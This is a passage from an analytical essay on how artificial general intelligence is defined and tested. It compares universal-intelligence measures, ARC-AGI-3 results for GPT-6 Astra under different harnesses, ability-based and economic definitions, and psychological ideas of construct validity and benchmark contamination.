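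The second line of the parity argument is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the same behaviour must earn the same verdict, or that the same rules of evidence apply to everyone. Only the rules of evidence need to be the same. If two students hand in the same brilliant essay and only one had a phone, a teacher can without prejudice give that student less credit, because he may have used the phone to write it.

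However, the teacher can take the phone away and set new questions. How a system was made matters to the extent that it offers an explanation of the system's behaviour other than intelligence, and some behaviour is hard to explain any other way. If a system produces a proof that no earlier mathematics paper contained, it cannot have got that proof from the papers it was trained on. Vannacci's appeal to the training objective does not explain such a proof either. Maudlin might answer that evolution and upbringing are the only processes known to have produced general intelligence, so a new process deserves extra suspicion. That is a reason to start with low odds, but good enough evidence can overcome them.

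The preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* attributes claims that AGI has arrived to a confusion about what performance shows. Some people who make these claims probably are confused. But Chen and his colleagues say explicitly that no single test is definitive and that the evidence accumulates, which is the right way to argue if behaviour is treated as evidence that can be overturned. They do, however, give too little weight to the rival explanations.

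### Definition, proof or evidence

Behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, but the two stronger claims about it are false. Block's machine is a counterexample both to the claim that intelligence is a kind of behaviour and to the claim that behaviour logically guarantees intelligence, even if nobody could build it. Given Shieber's limit on size, passing a long and unpredictable test would come close to guaranteeing that a system works out its answers, but not that it would do so equally well on questions unlike those in the test. The strength of behavioural evidence depends on how well rival explanations account for the same behaviour.

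A machine can also fail a behavioural test for reasons unrelated to intelligence, so failure is weaker evidence of a lack of intelligence than people sometimes assume. Turing pointed out that a man would fail if he had to pass for a machine. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games with the plain prompt and did better when told to use slang, but it would be wrong to conclude that this instruction made it intelligent.

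People can still define AGI as a level of performance. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do the accounts has good reason to do so, and could accept that Block's table and Searle's room would both be AGIs if they performed well enough. But meeting this definition would not show whether a system thinks.

Chen and his colleagues want more than the employer does. They compare the arrival of AGI to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin and write that we are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". A very large lookup table would not make us less alone in that sense, so they have to infer a mind from behaviour and rule out all the rival explanations.

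## How do the proposed tests of AGI work, and what verdicts do they give?

An operational definition of AGI has to specify what to measure, how to score it and what score is high enough. The AGI Society found many proposed tests but none that was generally accepted. In one, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Turing's imitation game measures how well a machine passes for a person. Other researchers have tried to measure reward across all possible environments, speed of learning, a profile of human abilities, rank among skilled adults, or paid work.

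### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence also has a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate.

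K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent gets a high score, Υ, by earning rewards in many environments, especially simple ones. A chess program scores close to zero because chess is only one environment and takes many bits to describe.

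Nobody can calculate this score, because finding K(μ) requires knowing that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run for a very long time without finishing, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will stop. Researchers can estimate the score by running an agent on a random sample of programs, as Legg and Joel Veness did with simple learning agents in 2011. The AGI Society also lists a related test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates interactive environments and suits agents of very different speeds and levels of intelligence.

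A worse problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for mazes can describe a maze in very few bits. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer whose language sets the lengths, but the theory doesn't specify which one to use.

Suppose there were only two environments, noughts and crosses and a maze. Agent A earns 0.9 in noughts and crosses and 0.2 in the maze, and agent B earns the reverse. On one machine, noughts and crosses takes 3 bits and the maze takes 6, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/64. A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/64 = 0.116, and B scores 0.2/8 + 0.9/64 = 0.039. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too, so B ranks above A.

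The choice of machine matters a great deal here because the formula puts most of its weight on the shortest programs, for which a difference of a few hundred bits is large. Switching machines changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a program that translates one language into the other. Mathematicians usually ignore that difference because a few hundred bits hardly matter for a program a million bits long.

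*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, a 2015 paper by Jan Leike and Hutter, shows how much scores depend on the choice of reference machine. They proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that repeats the same action for ever, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. They did this by choosing a language in which the shortest programs describe worlds that punish any departure from that agent's behaviour. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be optimal by this kind of measure, can score close to the minimum if the machine used to build it differs from the one used to score it. They concluded that the measure is subjective, a criticism that is hard to dismiss as hostile because Hutter co-wrote both papers.

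The formula also has no threshold for AGI, so even a perfect calculation would not determine whether Astra qualifies. It is more useful as a precise statement of what "general" could mean without reference to human beings.

### How quickly a system learns a new game

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a program that becomes superb at Go after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a person who becomes decent in a month. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which describes its latest test of this idea in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

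Each of the test's environments is a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and the picture changes only after a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, tu93, the player must discover that the screen shows a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random, aiming for levels that such a program would win at most once in 10,000 attempts.

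For each level, the foundation compares the number of moves the system made, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves, a system that takes 10 scores 100% and one that takes 20 scores 25%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Only moves count, so thinking between them doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on the third and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%, for the game. The final score is the average over all the games. A system beats the benchmark if it is on average at least as efficient as the human baseline on private games that it has never seen.

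To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only those who completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all, since a game needed only two successful players to be included. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the foundation's logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. "Human level" on this benchmark could reasonably mean a score of either 100% or about 50%.

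When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. One common failure it lists is that a model would understand what a single move did but misunderstand the game as a whole. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another.

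### Why the harness made such a difference

OpenAI found the 7.8% puzzling, since the same model had beaten a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers blamed the harness. OpenAI's models produce private reasoning before they reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it. Sol's score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

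ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra under both conditions. In the standard harness, the model keeps only what it writes in its visible notes. Astra wrote these in its own compressed shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize calls the other condition the Provider Adapter, which includes both of OpenAI's settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
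|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no private reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. A less dramatic reading is that Astra could already work out the games but kept losing track of its progress. This might also explain why low reasoning effort, oddly, did worse than none. A model that does no private reasoning has to put its thoughts in its notes, where they are kept, although ARC Prize does not offer this explanation.

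TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement in less than two months.

A shared harness is better for ranking models from different companies, and ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the standard harness is like asking someone with amnesia to play from his own notes. ARC Prize rightly refuses to count hints about these games on its official leaderboard, but the adapter's extra memory is a general feature of OpenAI's products.

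Also with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but this prediction was wrong. The foundation now says that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

Whether Astra was more efficient than people depends on which resource is counted. It used fewer moves than the human testers but cost more money. ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the set, or about $340 a game. Chollet's idea does not by itself specify which resource to count, and the foundation calls its decision to count only moves "opinionated".

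OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". The foundation still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games are a small sample of human skills. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. The foundation had already said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI. It is now thinking about tests of open-ended innovation.

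The foundation therefore cannot use its test to confirm that a system meets its definition of AGI. A low score in March was good evidence that a model was not an AGI by Chollet's standard, because a system that can learn any human skill should be able to learn these games. A high score only removes that reason for concluding that a model is not an AGI.

### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To test for it, they applied the methods psychologists use to measure human intelligence. Their test covers ten abilities, worth 10 points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

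| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
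| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Decide which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

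The threshold is 100. Hendrycks and his colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best available tests and companies cannot train their models on the answers. Testers therefore have to use their judgement, and two of them may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates several definitions of AGI on how well they settle claims, praises this one for specifying exactly which humans it means. It criticises the definition for not stating whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step.

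These scores are now out of date. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still took its scores from the original table. Nobody seems to have published a total for Astra. Its ARC-AGI-3 results would add little to that total, because Hendrycks and colleagues count such puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points.

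Astra's score for storing memories would be more interesting. GPT-5 scored zero because it could not retain what it learned from one day to the next. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one ability masks its lack of another. Their main example is a model that keeps a long record of recent events in its working memory because it cannot store them permanently. The adapter that took Astra to 99.9% does something similar by carrying summaries forward. That was enough for a video game, but Hendrycks and his colleagues doubt the method would work for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

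A total can also hide a complete failure. Suppose a system scores 60% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. The ordinary, or arithmetic, average is

(9 × 60% + 0%) / 10 = 54%.

The geometric average multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(0.6⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

The arithmetic average lets a strength make up for a weakness, while the geometric average is zero if any single score is zero. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires a reasonable level of every ability, since a mind that cannot remember anything new is badly impaired even if it does calculus well. Hendrycks and his colleagues make nearly the same point about their own total, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside it.

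Fourati worked from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5 and calculated a geometric average of 16%. Strictly, the average should be zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory, but he replaced that score with one millionth. If he had used one billionth, the result would have been about 8%. His preferred measure averages the results of a range of formulas, from the arithmetic average to ones that penalize low scores even more than the geometric average does, and GPT-5 scores 24% on it. He notes that this is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, but two such different scales could easily produce similar numbers by chance.

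The choice of average matters much less for deciding whether a system is an AGI. If no ability can score above 100%, each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do. So people who disagree about whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or had barely started should still agree about when a system reaches it.

### Rank among skilled adults

DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework rates performance and breadth separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the threshold for each level. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging" AGI, which performs roughly as well as an unskilled person. The framework placed systems from about 2024 at this level.

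To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The version of the framework in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes learning new skills among these tasks. The rating does not depend on how a system does the tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the ability to act in the physical world makes a system more general but is not required.

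The overall level depends on the minimum a system achieves across the tasks, so excelling at one task does not help much. A model could be a Virtuoso at mathematics and still be an Emerging AGI because most skilled adults run a project better than it does. This is a sensible way to treat uneven ability, but the framework does not include a list of tasks. If Astra beat the median professional on 65 of 100 tasks, someone who reads "most" as more than half would call it Competent, and someone who reads it as nearly all would not. The choice of tasks could probably change the result too. *Defining AI Agents* also reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's criticism that the framework recognises only "narrow" and "general" systems, although breadth comes in degrees. They propose five levels of breadth.

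The consultancy Forrester uses the word "competent" for something much weaker. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* assesses whether software can teach itself, collaborate and build tools, using criteria the firm published in August 2025. Forrester deserves some credit for setting these criteria before Astra existed. But its first stage requires only that a system work within one specific domain under close supervision, which many people would call narrow AI. As evidence of tool-building, the report cites software libraries that Astra wrote during the ARC-AGI-3 games, and presents them alongside the 62.7% score. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote them in a separate trial that let it run its own code, so they are not part of either main result.

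DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to supply what the Levels lacked. It argues that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines with people carefully enough, and it proposes a list of cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. According to Endigest, a service that automatically summarises engineering articles, the ten abilities are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Endigest also says that researchers would test an AI on each ability, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people and see where the AI falls in the distribution of human results.

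In March 2026, Google announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which invited outside researchers to build the tests. The framework cannot yet be used to determine whether any system is an AGI, because it still needs those tests.

DeepMind's two projects compare machines with different groups of people, which can change the verdict. Suppose Astra translates contracts better than 95% of the general population, most of whom speak only one of the two languages, but worse than most professional translators. In that task, it would be near the top of the human range under the 2026 procedure but below Competent under the Levels. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, which falls somewhere in between. That adult is somewhat idealised, since a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten abilities, and many real graduates would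 probably fall short of it.

### Paid work

The best-known economic definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, requires autonomy and better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work. To test whether a system meets it, someone would have to list the kinds of work, weight them, measure people and machines on each, and check that nobody was directing the machine. OpenAI has not published a procedure for this.

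In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI, proposed a more concrete test, the employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted systems that could learn many jobs, as people do, rather than a separate program for each. His measure gives partial credit and does not require a sharp line, but the fraction depends on whether one counts occupations or the amount of work. If an economy has ten occupations and a machine can do the four smallest, it can do 40% of the occupations but perhaps only 5% of the work.

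Nilsson's jobs include physical ones, so a language model without a robot would fail at cleaning, nursing and electrical work. The wording of OpenAI's charter does not exclude physical work either. DeepMind and Hendrycks deliberately exclude it, so a system could qualify as AGI under their definitions without being able to do a large part of the economy's work.

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI does paid work, and the results depend heavily on the size of the assignment. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and asked experienced professionals to compare AI models' work with human experts' work without knowing which was which. The best model equalled or beat the experts on just under half the tasks. About a month later Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, based on 240 complete freelance projects in fields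 such as design, architecture and video. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

The two studies used different fields and somewhat different systems, but the gap is probably mainly because a GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, while a freelance project requires many steps and fails if any important part is wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither figure describes Astra. The gap still matters for OpenAI's definition, because "highly autonomous" sounds more like the whole projects than the prepared tasks.

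The AGI Society lists several results that OpenAI reported for Astra on tests resembling office and technical work. They include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (jobs done by typing commands), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra can therefore do much of this work but also fails at much of it. The society gives no human scores for the same tasks, so these results do not show whether Astra outperforms people.

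Hendrycks and his colleagues reject all economic definitions of AGI. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions of dollars and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. This is a good objection to defining AGI by revenue, but it is weaker against the charter's definition, which depends on what work a system can do.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, who teaches and invests in AI, proposes a test of work called the Turing-AGI Test. As in Turing's test, there is a judge, who here designs an assignment lasting several days. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, does it on a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

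Because the judge invents the assignment and keeps it secret, developers cannot tune a system to it as they can to a published benchmark. The test also covers learning on the job, which most tests of office work leave out. But Ng does not say how many assignments a machine has to complete, and a single one would be poor evidence of generality. If a system could do 80% of remote jobs and the judge chose five at random, the system would pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Twenty assignments would reduce that to about 1%, but they would take months and each would require a skilled professional.

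Such a machine would also have to do more than any one person can. A good call-centre operator or accountant would fail most of the twenty assignments. OpenAI's charter and the Levels of AGI also require more than any one person can do, because they compare one system with the people best suited to each task. Hendrycks and his colleagues chose a single well-educated person as their standard because they think matching the combined skills of all experts is already superhuman. Ng would be pleased if every current system failed his test, since he hopes it will deflate the hype about AGI.

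### The verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The table lists each proposal's requirements and its verdict on Astra. "Not measured" means there seems to be no published result for Astra, not that Astra would fail.

| Test | What counts as enough | Result for Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | No threshold | Impossible to calculate exactly; no estimate known | None possible |
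| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | The human baseline for efficiency, averaged over unseen games | 62.7% | Below the baseline, but probably above the average tester |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | The same | 99.9% | Human level on this benchmark; ARC Prize does not call it AGI |
| Ten human abilities | 100% on every ability | Not measured; GPT-5 had 57% in 2025 | None |
| Levels of AGI | For "Competent": the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Not measured; systems of about 2024 were "Emerging" | None |
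| DeepMind's 2026 framework | Matching people across ten abilities | Not measured | None |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 41% to 73% on four tests of computer-based work, without human scores | Undecided |
| Nilsson's employment test | The larger the fraction of human jobs, the better | Not measured; Astra alone cannot do manual jobs | No for all jobs; fraction unknown |
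| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Doing unseen work over several days as well as a skilled human | Not measured | None |

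## Does passing a test of intelligence show intelligence?

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 reflects how well it played 55 unfamiliar games. The score is evidence that Astra can learn new skills in general only if the games measure that ability. Psychologists face the same problem when they test people, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its designers say it measures.

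### How psychologists check a test

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to investigate whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Not every test needs this kind of investigation. An employer can use a test of skill at manipulating blocks to hire people, without caring what it measures, provided that the people who do well on it turn out to be good at the job. Nobody can check a test of intelligence in this way, because people don't agree on another sure sign of intelligence to compare the results with.

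Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to examine many imperfect signs together. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no tendency to do so.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense a student's friends think he is, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt his thinking, but hardly at all with his career aims. That pattern fits anxiety and counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the full set of expected connections a nomological network.

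A test can become more trustworthy than the judgements it was based on. People first judged heat by touch, then found that a column of mercury gave more consistent results, and now trust thermometers over touch. In the same way, people could in principle come to trust a good enough test of AGI over their own impressions of a machine.

But the people who use a test have to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking others and one who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI means learning efficiently may accept ARC-AGI-3 as a relevant test, while someone who thinks it means running a business has little reason to.

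Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. IQ tests have better support than most, since the general ability they measure predicts education, job performance and health, but all of that evidence comes from studies of people.

### A program that passed IQ tests

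A student project showed that an IQ test can be a poor measure of a machine's intelligence. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the program, which had about 960 lines of Perl code and scored close to the human average of 100.

They had noticed that IQ tests keep using the same few kinds of question. The program first checked each question for keywords. If "insert", "what" or "which" appeared with a word such as "number" or "series", followed by a row of digits, it treated the question as a number sequence and tried a fixed list of patterns. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it would find a constant difference of 3 and answer 19. It could also solve mixed patterns such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number from the third on is the sum of the previous two plus 2, making the next number 32.

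Another common question asks for letters that finish one word and begin the next, as in "wi..nt". The program searched a list of 25,143 words for letters that worked, such as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent". It could not read the question as printed, so somebody first had to retype it as "2-wi-nt".

The program could not attempt picture puzzles, grids of numbers, directions or odd-one-out questions. When Sanghi and Dowe could not enter a question, they gave the program the average mark it would get by guessing, for example a quarter of a point if there were four options.

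| Test | Program's score | Human average given for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A Norwegian test | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |

The program averaged 96 across all twelve tests. It did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding, and badly on tests of general knowledge and language.

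When a person scores 108 on an IQ test, we can reasonably guess that he can also follow a recipe or explain why he was late. The program had methods for answering a few kinds of question, which covered much of the test, and it could do nothing else. Those methods worked on sequences that were new to it, so unlike Block's imagined machine, it was not relying on stored answers.

"Passed" is a generous description, given the retyping and the marks for guessing. But a better program would not have made the test any more valid, because it could have scored higher and still been unable to do something as ordinary as explain why it was late. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, thought that with the budget of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, the program would probably have excelled on a very wide range of IQ tests.

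Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were answering the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to have their machines take a set of specially written intelligence tests. They agreed that Detterman's experts could find questions that the average person would get right and a machine would get wrong. They compared these questions to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. CAPTCHAs separate people from current machines, and designers replace them once machines can solve them, but reading distorted letters takes very little intelligence. The same worry applies to any AGI benchmark whose designers choose tasks because today's models fail them.

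Psychologists call a question hard if few people get it right. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that difficulty can't be defined this way for machines, because there is no standard population of machines, and a programmer could write a program that solves the hardest questions and fails the easiest. A test that Hernández-Orallo helped devise in 1998 avoided this problem by calculating the difficulty of each sequence from the length of the shortest program that generates it. People's scores on the test correlated strongly with their IQ test results, but the little Perl program did slightly better than people.

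### Do abilities go together in machines?

IQ tests work for people partly because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, as Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a general factor, g, a single score per person that accounts for as much of the variation across all the tests as possible, typically 40% to 60%. Psychologists disagree about whether g corresponds to anything real, such as the efficiency of the nervous system. Two tests might correlate only because both draw on some of the same small skills. Either way, a short test gives an examiner some information about abilities it did not include.

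Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models. He treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. More than half of the scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. In the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science), one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than g does in people.

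Some of this is trivial, since newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, but when Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell only to 77%. LLMs do seem to have a g factor, at least as a statistical summary, although Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubted in 2012 whether machines have one at all. A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore evidence that an LLM will do well on the others. We can't infer the same about a machine like the IQ program, because engineers build LLMs by similar methods from similar text, and Sanghi built her program in a completely different way.

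The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. He compared seven models from the year to March 2024 with seven from the following six months, and the factor's share dropped from 92% to 77%. He attributes this to companies beginning to specialise, some in code and others in long chains of reasoning. But the groups are small, and the average score also rose from 59% to 80%. When scores bunch near the top of a benchmark, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between models. The share dropped further, to 64%, among four models tested on four benchmarks, but he accepts that four models are too few to establish that a second factor has appeared.

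Krakauer also subtracted the common factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the subtraction alone would produce most of that result. The common factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, whatever the models are like. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more informative. One is between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and the other is between school arithmetic and coding.

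He concludes that AI is moving away from AGI and towards a more varied collection of skills. This follows only if AGI means a strong common factor. The "general" in g means that scores on different tests rise and fall together, not that a system has every ability. Even if none of the 39 models could remember yesterday's conversation, the factor would have been just as strong, because none of the five main benchmarks tests that. If every model got full marks on all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, the factor would disappear, because there would be no differences between models left for it to explain.

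### How a good score can mislead

Any analysis of benchmarks also depends on the scores meaning what they appear to mean. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, describes several ways scores can mislead.

One problem is contamination, when the test questions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff, and much worse on those published afterwards. Mitchell calls this a strong indication that it had already seen the earlier ones. The problems could instead have become harder right after the cutoff, but that would be quite a coincidence.

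Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that adding irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems made every model they tested do substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver who subtracts the small ones gets 185. The models' scores on the original problems had therefore overstated how reliably they could do school arithmetic. All of these models are older than Astra, so the result does not show that Astra would make the same mistake.

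Sometimes the test items are flawed. The Yale Review describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside the malignant lesions. Flawed items can also lower a score. When Krakauer fitted a curve to the best results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it levelled off at 94%. One possible reason is that some of the official answers are wrong, so even a model that answered every question correctly would lose marks. This is only a guess, because he fitted the curve to seven points, and his curve for a coding benchmark levels off at an impossible 104%.

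Developers can also tune a system to a test without seeing its questions, as Sanghi and Dowe did when they studied the usual kinds of IQ question and wrote code for them. Cronbach and Meehl judge coaching by what else it improves. If lessons raise a pupil's schoolwork along with his test score, the test may well be measuring something real, but if they raise only the score, it is a poor measure of his ability. They also suggest testing how far scores move when people are given different instructions, such as "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer". Jones and Bergen ran an experiment of this kind on the Turing test, in which a persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate.

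Testers can reduce contamination by writing new questions or keeping them private. The programming problems published after 2021 gave a better idea of GPT-4's ability than the older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than on the private ones, but the private games are harder, so the gap does not measure how much the model had learned from the public ones.

Keeping the questions private would not have made the IQ program fail. As Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note, it passed tests that were new but used familiar kinds of question. An examiner would have needed to ask a new kind. Sanghi and Dowe admitted that the program would fail a test that departed from the usual types, although a person would probably understand most of the questions.

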